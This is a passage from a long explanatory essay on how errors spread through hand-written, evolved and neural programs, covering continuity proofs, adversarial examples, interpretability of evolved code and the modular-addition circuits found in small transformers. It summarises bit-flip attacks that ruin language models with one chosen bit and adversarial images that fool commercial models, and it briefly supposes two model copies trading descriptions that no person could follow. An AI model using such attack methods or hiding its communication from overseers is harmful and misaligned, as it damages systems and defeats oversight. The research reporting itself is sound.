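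| MD5 hashing | 29% | 1% |
| Average of the ten | 66% | 37% |

MD5 turns a text into a short string. Its designers wanted similar texts to produce completely different strings, so it makes sense that errors spread through it.

To find out why so many errors did no harm, Danglot and colleagues read the code at the most tolerant places. Quicksort can divide the list around any of its items, so picking the wrong one only slows the sort. The program for polynomials repeats its calculation until the answer is accurate enough, so an error usually just delays the answer. The edge detector averages the brightness of neighbouring pixels, which removes a small error in one of them. Some code tolerates errors in only one direction. The program for common sequences still works if it reserves one row of memory too many, but fails every time if it reserves one too few.

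Some of the percentages are too high because the inputs were too easy. MD5 still gave the right result when it left one loop early on texts of 100 characters, but not on a text of 10,000. The experiment also counts a list with two neighbouring items swapped as equally wrong as a scrambled one. It refutes the claim that small errors always ruin the result, but doesn't show how wrong the incorrect results were.

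Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites a study by Cho in which over 80% of single-bit flips of the kind radiation causes had no detectable effect on a program's behaviour.

### How errors disappear inside a program

Many operations give the same output for several different inputs, and an error disappears when the wrong input and the right one lead to the same output. Suppose a program calculates how many 12-item boxes each of two customers needs and reports the larger number. The first customer orders 40 items, which need 4 boxes, and the second orders 70, which need 6, so the program reports 6. If an error turns 40 into 41, the program still calculates 4 boxes for the first customer. If the error turns 40 into 60, the program calculates 5 but still reports 6. The report changes only if the error raises the first order to at least 73.

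Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also erase errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 gives exactly 1,000,000. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, generated ten random expressions, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications, and replaced a small part of each. In nine of them, the replacement did not change the output for any of the 1,001 inputs they tried. In the tenth, where the replaced part was closest to the output, 26 outputs changed very slightly.

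The effect is strong in programs that grew large during evolution. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, evolved ten programs to produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The search ran for 1,000 generations without a size limit, and the resulting trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes. Five of the programs passed all 20 test cases. Langdon then replaced every intermediate value, one at a time, with a random integer, and 99.7% of the outputs did not change.

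Each level of nesting reduced an error's chance of surviving by 18% to 28%. At 20% per level, about 11% of errors would survive ten levels and 1% would survive twenty. When the effect of adding 1 to a value disappeared partway through the tree, it disappeared at a multiplication by zero in about a fifth of cases. In nearly all the others, it disappeared at a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default value when the requested position doesn't exist.

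The 99.7% figure reflects bloat more than good design. In the smallest tree, a random value changed at least one answer at 7.5% of the nodes (about 58). In a tree of 53,305 nodes, the share was 0.032% (about 17). The larger tree has fewer sensitive nodes, but its percentage is so low mainly because it contains so much code that hardly matters. Human-written code can also be nested deeply enough for errors to disappear. Langdon's *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* found that in a C program for processing images, almost all code changes below 30 nested functions had no effect outside the program, excluding changes that the software itself detected.

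This tolerance makes testing harder. Langdon points out that an error that disappears before reaching the output also escapes the tests, and a customer's input may later expose it.

### Proving that a program responds smoothly

A slightly wrong input is easier to analyse than a corrupted intermediate value, because mathematics already has a definition of a smooth response. A program is continuous if its output changes by as little as one likes, provided the change to its input is small enough. Lipschitz continuity is stricter and puts a number K on the response:

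change in output ≤ K × change in input

Many programs that branch are continuous, even though a tiny change in input can switch them from one branch to another. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows how to prove this. One of its examples returns x/2 if x is greater than 2 and −5x + 11 otherwise. Each branch is continuous, so only the switch at x = 2 needs checking, and both formulas give 1 there. The steepest slope is 5, so K = 5, and an input error of 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05. If the 11 were a 12, the output would jump from 2 to 1 as x rose past 2.

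Sorting is continuous with K = 1, although sorting programs are full of branches. Sorting 3, 9 and 4 gives 3, 4 and 9. If errors of up to 1 turn the list into 4, 8.5 and 3.5, sorting gives 3.5, 4 and 8.5. The items that were 3 and 4 have swapped places, but the value at each position in the sorted list has changed by at most 0.5.

Chaudhuri and colleagues built a mostly automatic tool for proving programs continuous and tried it on 13 continuous algorithms. It succeeded on 11 but failed on two, including Quicksort, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a program is discontinuous. The method also assumes exact arithmetic, with no rounding. More recent work on such proofs includes *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026).

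Some tasks are discontinuous no matter how well the program is written. Suppose a program must choose the most valuable items it can buy for 10 dollars, and the only item available costs exactly that. If the price rises by a cent, the program can't buy the item, and the value of the best choice drops to zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and recommend the method for parts of them.

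Google's evolved scheduling formula falls between these cases. It is continuous as long as the job takes some share of both resources, but no single K works for all inputs, because m/c changes very quickly when c is small. If m is 0.5, raising c from 0.010 to 0.011 changes the score by about 4.5. If either share is zero, the formula divides by zero and fails, unless the surrounding code prevents it. A reader can work this out from the formula's four terms without running the scheduler.

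A commentary in Communications of the ACM suggests that testing works in practice because "programmers naturally strive toward continuity". Evolutionary search does not favor continuity unless the evaluator rewards it, although a language model may have learned to favor it from human code. None of this work compared the continuity of evolved and hand-written programs.

### Small changes that flip a network's answer

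A network whose units output max(0, input) is always continuous, and its scores change by at most some constant K times the change in its input. But K can be very large and the final choice of a label is not continuous, so a small change in the input can still change the label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described images that people can't tell from ordinary ones but that networks classify wrongly. Researchers now call them adversarial examples.

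Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool networks because networks behave largely like weighted sums. Suppose a sum runs over 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each of the others by 0.01 raises the sum by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only 0.1, a hundredth as much, even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

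The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. By the same calculation, chosen changes to the six inputs of the small scheduling network would have only about 2.4 times the effect of random ones. This weakness comes largely from having many inputs, and a hand-written or evolved sum over 10,000 pixels would share it. The calculation also explains why a network can still do well on ordinary test images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggests that adversarial examples are extremely unlikely to occur by chance, yet lie close to virtually every test image.

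Years of work on defences have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that the standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks used by the benchmark RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applied AutoAttack to RobustBench networks on 1,000 photographs, letting each colour value change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. One network correctly classified 79.1% of the original photographs and 53.1% of the altered ones. Another network's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 38.8%.

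General-purpose models are vulnerable too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers altered a picture of a pizza, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described elephants. The attack did not need access to the models' weights. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds, and the companies have since released newer models.

### Random and chosen bits

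The effect of one flipped bit depends on its position. If 0.5 is stored in a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit gives about 0.5005, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives 32,768.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random bit flips in OPT-125M, a language model with about 125 million weights stored in 8 bits each. Each of 500 trials flipped about 3 bits in 10,000, or up to 300,000 bits in total. In most trials, the model's ability to predict text stayed close to normal. In 26 trials (5.2%) it collapsed, and the researchers found single bits that could reproduce such a collapse when flipped. This pattern differs from the gradual decline that the claim about networks predicts.

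An attacker doesn't have to wait for an unlucky bit. *BitFlipScope* (2025) summarises attacks in which 13 flipped bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and three cut the accuracy of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to zero. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, needed only one bit for most of the language models they tried. They estimated the damage from each flip as

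|slope of the error with respect to the weight| × |change in the weight|

and tested the 100 most promising candidates. They considered only flips that kept a weight within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would not notice. One such flip took Qwen3-14B, a model with 14.8 billion weights, from 77% to zero on a multiple-choice exam.

The search found 40 bits in that model that could each push its score below the level of guessing. The model has about 237 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in 6 billion tries, though some untested bits may also be harmful. Attacks limited to 8-bit weights were harder, and one bit was enough in 11 of 14 cases.

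The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a way to change the computer's memory, such as RowHammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of memory until bits in a neighbouring row flip. With that much access, an attacker could surely ruin an ordinary program too. Quicksort has three places where adding 1 to an integer broke the output every time. People can find such weak points in a short program by reading the code, whereas in a network they can use the gradient used in training to find the weights that would do the most damage if changed.

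### Loud and silent failure

A program can fail loudly, for example with a crash or a type error, or silently, by producing a wrong answer that looks like any other. Failures in the quicksort experiment were rarely loud, although exact instructions ought to favour loud failure. Of the 33,919 runs that failed after Danglot and colleagues added 1 to an integer, only 564 (1.7%) stopped with an error. The rest returned a wrong list.

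Classical genetic programming makes visible failures even rarer. Rules such as protected division and the default value in Langdon's look-up function return plausible numbers where an ordinary program would have stopped with an error. Anyone deploying such a program could replace these rules with error messages and check whether any appear on real inputs.

Networks also usually fail silently, because they turn almost any list of numbers into another list of numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues note that networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, so the confidence score gives no warning. Some bit flips, however, produce invalid numbers that stop the calculation with an error. The language models that scored zero after one flip gave no error message, but users would probably notice the failure, because random guessing would score 25% on that exam.

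For someone relying on a system, a silent failure is usually worse than a crash, because after a crash they know to restart the system or switch to a backup. A crash is worse when no backup exists and a poor answer is tolerable. For example, a wrong score from the scheduling function wastes some capacity, but a crash could stop the scheduler from placing any jobs. Engineers can also add checks that detect some silent failures. An assertion can check that a sorted list is in order and contains the original items. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can be used to detect nearly all accidental bit flips in stored code or weights. There is no similarly simple check for whether a network has named the right animal.

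### What exact meaning makes provable

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input an attacker might choose. The limit K = 5 in the example above holds for all inputs, and it follows from the exact meaning of two formulas and a comparison.

The operations inside a trained network are equally exact, so the same reasoning applies to it. Multiplying the layers' K values gives a limit for the whole network, but this soon becomes too loose to use. Ten layers with K = 3 give a limit of 3^10, or 59,049, even if the network's real response is far milder. Proofs about code can be loose for the same reason. For the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes, Chaudhuri and colleagues' tool proved K = N² for a map with N roads, when the true value is N. With 100 roads, that is 10,000 instead of 100. Length is the main obstacle, so a bloated evolved program may be harder to prove things about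 than a small network.

A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. For a sorting program, "the output is the input in ascending order" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise definition of a picture of a pedestrian. For image classifiers, people can try to prove something narrower, such as that changing each colour value by up to 4 steps never alters the label of one particular photograph. Such a proof still assumes that the computer carries out the stored code and weights correctly, so it does not rule out errors caused by a flipped bit.

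## Reading an evolved program

A proof needs a precise statement of what a program does, and an evolved program usually comes without one. Nobody designed its logic, so a reader has to recover it from the code. One way to do this is:

1. Delete code that has no effect on the output.
2. Simplify the rest, with algebra where possible.
3. Name each quantity after what it measures.
4. Use this description to predict the output for new inputs.
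5. Run the program on those inputs, and revise the description if a prediction fails.

The reader should work on a copy, because code that does nothing on the available tests may matter for other inputs. This happened with a few PushGP programs, which stopped passing the unseen cases after Helmuth and colleagues shortened them. The last two steps guard against misunderstanding a program that seems easy to follow.

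### The Borg scheduling function

Novikov and colleagues printed in full the scheduling function that an early version of AlphaEvolve found for Borg. With c and m again the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use, the score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The code has no idle parts, because deleting any term changes some of the choices. But algebra makes it clearer:

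m/c + c/m = 2 + (c − m)²/(cm)

The 2 is the same for every machine, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other two terms are penalties. The first, c + m, is the load the job would put on the machine. The second, (c − m)²/(cm), measures the mismatch between the two shares. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they diverge.

The names in the published code are less helpful. The code uses the names `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` for the shares the job would use up, but a residual is normally what is left over. A reader who trusted the names would think the function gives high scores to machines with little left over, when it does the opposite.

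The shares are equal when the job needs processors and memory in the same ratio as the machine has them free. For example, a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB leaves 6 processors and 12 GB on a machine that had 8 processors and 16 GB free. That is still 2 GB per processor, so neither resource will run out long before the other.

A reader might now predict that emptier machines score higher. The table tests this.

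| c | m | Load | Mismatch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.25 | −4.3 |

The prediction holds for the first two rows but fails for the third, where the machine has as much free processor capacity as the one above it and twice as much free memory, yet scores lower. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, a machine that the job would fill completely beats one where it would use only 1% of the free processor capacity and 4% of the free memory. The load can't exceed 2 on a machine with room for the job, so it is always outweighed by a mismatch above 2, which occurs when one share is more than about 3.7 times the other. The function is better described as favoring a matching ratio and using the amount of free space mainly to choose between machines that match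 about equally well.

These predictions are about scores. Predicting where a job will go is harder, because Borg's final choice also depends on other objectives.

Reading the code also suggests a fix for the division by zero that occurs when a job requests no processor capacity. When a job requests very little processor capacity, the term m/c dominates the score. For any one job, this term is proportional to the machine's free processors divided by its free memory, so such jobs go to machines with plenty of memory and few processors to spare, which makes sense. An engineer could rank machines by that ratio when the request is exactly zero.

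Reading the formula is not enough to tell how much capacity it saves, so it had to be tested. The function beat the one in production on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results and showed an average gain of 0.7% of computing resources. A mistake could have done little harm, because the function only ranks machines that can run the job.

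Novikov and colleagues cited interpretability as one reason for choosing AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, but they published no measurement of it, such as how well engineers could predict the function's choices. It is easy to believe that a formula with four terms and two inputs is interpretable, but this one case is weak evidence about evolved programs in general.

### Idle code, disguised constants and wrong comments

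Most evolved programs are messier. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they read some of them. They were looking for pairs of permutations (orderings of n items) with a large d-invariant, a number calculated from each pair. They had found pairs by hand with a d-invariant of 2n − 5 when n is odd and 2n − 4 when n is even.

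The researchers first ran FunSearch with n = 11 and got a program that reached 17, equal to their own result. The program returned three permutations although the task needs two, and the evaluator ignored the third.

The program also contained the expression `n//3`, which divides n by 3 and rounds down. With n = 13, the program scored only 13. A second run, starting from this program, changed the expression to `n//4` and reached 21, again equal to 2n − 5. Ellenberg and colleagues then tried other values by hand and found that 3 seemed to work best for every n. Both expressions had produced that value, since `n//3` is 3 when n = 11 and `n//4` is 3 when n = 13. Someone who took `n//3` literally might have looked for a reason why a third of the items should matter.

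Some edits have no reason behind them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that an AlphaEvolve search can keep raising the score slightly by chance, without real progress. The only explanation for a constant that survived this way is that it happened to suit the test cases.

Ellenberg and colleagues next used AlphaEvolve, scoring its programs on all n from 10 to 50. An overnight run produced a long program whose results grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. Much of the code did nothing useful. The program included a general search method, simulated annealing, which they believe almost never ran. It also searched through a large class of constructions but always chose the same one.

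Before they simplified the code, the outputs gave them a clue. If α(n) is the d-invariant that the program reaches, then in the range they tested

α(2n) = 2α(n) + n

With α(2) = 1, this gives 4, 12 and 32 for n = 4, 8 and 16. For n = 64 it gives 192, while the earlier construction gives 124.

When n is a power of two, the small part of the program that determined its output has a very short description. The first permutation lists the numbers from 0 to n − 1 in order, with the binary digits of each reversed. For n = 8, the number 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The full list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the second permutation is the same list backwards. Within a few days, Ellenberg and colleagues understood why this works and proved it for every power of two, including sizes not used in the search.

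AlphaEvolve's program may have been so much more bloated partly because its prompt, unlike FunSearch's, didn't include a request for short code. But the two systems also differ in other ways, such as FunSearch's bias toward building on shorter programs. In classical genetic programming, researchers often limit program size. One study of evolved formulas capped them at 100 nodes, on the grounds that anything larger would certainly be unreadable.

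Comments in an evolved program can also mislead the reader. Novikov and colleagues printed part of the program that AlphaEvolve evolved for matrix multiplication, with the comments the language model wrote. One comment describes the lines below it as adding gradient noise, but the code adds the noise to the numbers being optimised, after the gradient step. The next few lines add random noise to the same numbers again. The sum of two independent normal draws with standard deviations a and b is a normal draw with standard deviation √(a² + b²), so a reader could merge the two steps, although the comments make them look like different ideas.

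A comment can even state the opposite of what the code does. EoH, a system similar to FunSearch, evolved a bin-packing rule that puts each item in the bin with the highest score. One line adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the space left after placing the item would be more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. The comment describes this as a term "to penalize large bins", but the line gives bins with a lot of room an extra 0.5, which makes small items more likely to go into an empty bin.

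The evaluator accepted both programs because it ran only the code. A reader can treat each comment as a prediction to test, starting by deleting all the comments and checking whether the code alone leads to the same description.

### What mathematicians learned from FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, by which they mean clearly easier to read than a list of numbers. This standard is easy to meet, but it is often the right one in mathematics, where computer searches usually produce only such a list. One of their results is a collection of 237,984 vectors generated by a program of only a few lines.

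Researchers who read the evolved program for the eight-dimensional cap set noticed that a point's priority depends on whether coordinates equally far from either end, such as the second and second-to-last, have the same value. This suggested describing the set in terms of reflections. They simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction of all 512 points. The construction shares some properties with the Hill cap, a well-known set of 112 points in six dimensions.

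The researchers learned more from a related program that built an admissible set, a collection of vectors that specifies how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Such sets give a lower bound on C, the factor by which the largest possible cap set grows with each extra dimension in the long run. The evolved program raised the best known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

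The code handled the 12 coordinates in four groups of three, which led Romera-Paredes and colleagues to suspect a symmetry. They checked the set and found that rotating the three coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry and raised the lower bound to 2.2202, a gain several times as large as the first. According to a first-person account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the symmetric search space was much smaller, which let the researchers find much larger sets quickly. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved.

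The researchers could say exactly what the program built for both the permutations and FunSearch's cap set of 512 points, but they could explain the result only in the case of the permutations. Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on both projects, writes with colleagues that they still have no satisfying account of why the cap set is so large, and that there may not be one.

### How much the bin-packing rules explain

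Romera-Paredes and colleagues also read several of FunSearch's bin-packing rules and found a common strategy. The rules follow best fit only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left. The short example rule in their paper has clear comments, which they added by hand.

Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez examined the published rules line by line in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. The easier one, c12, is for bins of size 150 and items of size 20 to 100. It scores each bin by the gap the item would leave.

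| Gap left | Score |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 (six separate cases) | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 in it. Some bin therefore always scores at least 0.99, so the program never picks a bin that would be left with a gap between 8 and 21. The six cases that score those gaps can be reduced to one. The reduced program is close to a simpler rule, which puts each item in the tightest bin if the gap would be at most 7, and otherwise in the first bin that would have more than 21 left. This simpler rule used as many bins as c12 on 68.8% of 1,000 test problems and differed by one bin on the rest.

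It is also clear why c12 works. No item is smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than that can never be filled. Leaving larger gaps helps only if enough items are still to come to fill them. Herrmann and Pallez tested this and found that best fit does better than c12 with fewer than 90 items.

The other rule, c14, which Sim and colleagues call FSW, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It calculates a score for each bin from a formula with squares and cubes, then changes the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Herrmann and Pallez could work out that, with these steps alone, the rule would use a perfect fit if there was one and otherwise open a new bin. The last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so the choice depends on the order in which the bins are stored.

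From there Herrmann and Pallez had to experiment, so they compared c14's choices, item by item, with those of worst fit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use. The choices usually matched, except that c14 opened a new bin when worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. So c14 roughly follows the same strategy as c12, although no threshold near 20 appears in its code. They conclude that they studied c14 much as they would have studied a black box.

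They then wrote a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It puts an item in the tightest bin if that would leave a gap of at most a. If not, it uses a bin where the gap would be at least b, or opens a new bin if there is none. On the problems for which FunSearch had evolved its rules, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14. They chose the best a and b for each type of problem, which may account for some of the small differences. But the whole process took minutes on a laptop, and the rule can be adjusted for other item sizes.

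Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the evolved rules are largely opaque, even to experts, but that description fits c14 much better than c12. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the main idea correctly from the code. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that it helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed. The comparison shows that length is a poor guide to readability, since the rule with 11 cases was easy to simplify and the compact formula was not.

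### Asking people to read formulas

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues measured readability with an online quiz. They generated 1,000 random formulas of the kind that genetic programming starts from. Some questions tested whether people could simulate a formula, for example by estimating its output for given inputs. Others tested whether they understood the role of one variable, for example by asking whether the output stays within limits as that variable changes. The 334 participants gave 2,672 answers and rated their confidence in each.

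Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a simple model to the result:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5g

Here ℓ is the number of symbols, o the number of operations, f the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (such as sines and square roots), and g the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another. Length has little effect in this model compared with nesting.

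Counting the multiplication by −1, the scheduling formula has 13 symbols and six operations, all basic arithmetic. Its score under the model is 79.1 − 2.6 − 3.0 = 73.5, compared with 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2 for the much shorter formula sin(cos x). These scores are rough, because the model had an average error of about 26 points and was fitted to only 73 groups of answers. The quiz formulas were also small and had no practical meaning, whereas an engineer reading the scheduling formula knows what processors and memory are.

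The readability model takes little compute, so a search can use it. Virgolin and colleagues evolved formulas for 13 data sets, scoring them on accuracy and predicted readability, and compared this with the usual practice of keeping formulas short. At the same level of trade-off, their formulas were at least as accurate. They call the formulas arguably more interpretable too, but did not test this with readers.

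Interpretability depends on the observer, as *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024) points out. A physicist may find a sine function natural where an accountant would not, so a single model of interpretability for everyone may be the wrong goal. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) describes a system that learns what a user finds readable from feedback given during the search. In experiments with 61 engineering students, the system learned interpretability estimates specific to each user.

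### The LINT score

Quizzes need volunteers, and longer programs need volunteers who can code. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the volunteers with GPT-4. One copy of the model describes a program in everyday language, without going through it line by line. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the program. A third checks that the description isn't just code in disguise. The LINT score of n programs is

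LINT = (1/n) · Σ B(original, rebuilt)

where B measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. The second copy gets five attempts at each program, and the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues tried this on ten standard C programs, such as one that lists prime numbers, and on ten programs for the same tasks from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the standard programs and none of the contest entries. This is a very easy test of the score, because a language model told only "It calculates factorials" can write the program from memory. No such familiar phrase exists for a newly evolved rule.

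Their second experiment is more informative about bloat. They took 30 policies for a strategy game, 20 from an automatic search and ten written by people, and added code that did not change how the policies played. The table shows how often each rebuilt policy chose the same actions as the original.

| Policies | Original code | Some useless code added | More useless code added |
|---|---|---|---|
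| From the search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

For the policies from the search, the larger addition was only 23 lines, but it removed nearly all the value of the description, since a different policy picked at random from the same set gave 73.3% agreement. This is good evidence that idle code makes a program harder to understand, at least for GPT-4.

The two rows don't show that people write clearer policies than a search does, because the human policies were in Java, the others were in a small language made for the game, and the amounts of added code differed. Bashir and colleagues did not compare LINT scores with how well human readers performed, and they still regard studies of human readers as the gold standard. A model may also have more information about a game than the intended reader, and the same program could score differently with a newer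 model than GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a target for a search, because the two copies of the model might then pass the program between them in descriptions that no person could follow.

### Reading a whole run

The final program is only one of hundreds or thousands that a search produces. Earlier versions can show when an idea appeared and how much it added to the score, but few people have time to read them all. Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and graduate students for *EvoMaestro* and found that existing displays overwhelmed them with code and scores without showing the idea behind each program. An experienced user on the research team had been copying programs into ChatGPT to ask what that idea was.

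EvoMaestro shows the run as a tree, with each program linked to its parent. Users can open a program, read the language model's summary of its latest edit, compare it with another program and ask an assistant to explain particular lines. They can also suggest a change in ordinary language, merge two programs or prevent a program from being used to produce more.

One of the researchers used it for about 16 hours over a week on a problem of routing traffic between computers. After 92 programs, the best scored about 44,000. The search's summary mentioned limits on the number of attempts, so the researcher checked the running times and found that the leading programs never took more than 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. The researcher suggested that the programs keep searching until just before the time limit, which raised the score to 44,500. Merging the result with a different approach raised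 the score to 45,000, and the run ended at 45,800. There was no parallel run without these interventions, so the search might have made some of the same gains by itself.

Liang and colleagues then asked 12 people to use both EvoMaestro and the standard display of ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system. On a scale of 1 to 7 for how well each helped them understand the run, participants gave EvoMaestro an average of 6.2 and the standard display 4.65. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. They rated the assistant that explains code highest of all the features.

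These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood the programs. Participants also had to describe the programs' strategies, but Liang and colleagues report no score for the accuracy of those descriptions. They acknowledge that the generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. A convincing explanation of faulty code could therefore raise the ratings while making the reader's understanding worse. An experimenter could test understanding by asking participants to predict what a program does on new inputs, as in the quiz on formulas.

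### Code with an author

Someone reading hand-written code can often ask the programmer why a line is there or find the reason in a design document. For Borg's hand-written scoring function, Verma and colleagues explained why Google's engineers moved from spreading jobs out to a hybrid rule and what it was meant to achieve, but they did not print the formula. The formula for Borg's evolved scoring function is public, but the reader has to infer its purpose. The explanation is more useful for deciding whether a rule's goal still suits the company, while the formula is more useful for calculating what the rule will do with a given job.

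Recorded intentions also help a reader recognise mistakes. If a programmer had written the evolved formula, they might have noted that every job requests some processor capacity, and the division by zero would then be a known limit. Without such a note, an engineer has to find out whether any jobs request none.

Asking a language model to explain an evolved program it wrote is a poor substitute for asking a programmer about hand-written code. The program may combine edits from many separate calls to the model, and a model asked later can only interpret the code as any other reader would. A summary saved when an edit was made is closer to a programmer's note. But selection kept the edit because it raised the score, and the edit may have raised the score for a different reason than the summary gives.

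Hand-written code can lose its advantage when programmers leave and documents go out of date. Bashir and colleagues cite research that found no effective automatic measure of how understandable ordinary code is. An evolved program always has an evaluator, so a reader who doubts the purpose of a line can delete it, run the evaluator again and see how much the score changes. Many hand-written programs have no such measure of success.

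An engineer who decides to keep an evolved program can write the missing document. For the Borg function, it would take half a page and contain the simplified formula, the meanings of load and mismatch, the five scores in the table, and a warning about jobs that request no processor capacity or no memory.

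## Reading a trained network, and whether code is easier at equal ability

An evolved program is already divided into instructions with known meanings, whereas a trained network comes as lists of numbers, and a reader has to identify its parts before working out what each one does.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small trained network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The same task takes one line of code, `(a + b) % 113`. The network was a single-layer transformer, the design behind most language models, with about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

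A clock face shows the method that the network learned. Each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network spaces the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle in a similar way and stores each position as a cosine and a sine. If the inputs have angles x and y, two standard identities give the position of their sum:

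cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network then scores each possible answer by cos(x + y − z), where z is the answer's angle. The score is highest, at 1, when z matches x + y.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart, with 113 steps in a full turn. On the first circle, an answer off by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 steps away, nearly a full turn, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. When the scores from all five circles are added with equal weight, the same wrong answer gets 1.4 and the right answer gets 5.

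Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into regular waves. A pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so they checked with ablations, in which they removed or replaced part of the network and measured how its error changed.

| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 intermediate units with formulas made of sines and cosines | Rises by 3%, with no change in accuracy |
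| Remove any one of the five circles from the final scores | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except the five circles from the final scores | Falls by 70% |
| Remove all five circles from the output of the intermediate units | Becomes worse than guessing |

This is strong evidence, and the method resembles deleting a line of evolved code and rerunning the evaluator. But code is already divided into lines, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to discover that circles were the right parts to remove. They report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, even though the task was simple and they knew the correct answer to every sum.

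Reading the weights also showed that the circles were already forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the error on unseen pairs stayed flat. However, the measure that detected this relied on the five circles in the finished network, so it could not have been used to make forecasts during training.

### Disagreement about the same network

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that small changes in design can lead to different algorithms. Some networks added angles as described above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the midpoint between the two inputs' positions, which it calls the Pizza. The line through the center on which the midpoint falls identifies the sum. On a clock face, for example, every pair that adds up to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, including 1 and 5, 2 and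 4, and 7 and 11 (since 18 counts as 6).

The Pizza method has a weakness that makes it detectable. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify any sum. In a network that uses this method, the score for the right answer should shrink as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in such a network, a formula with this shrinking effect explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

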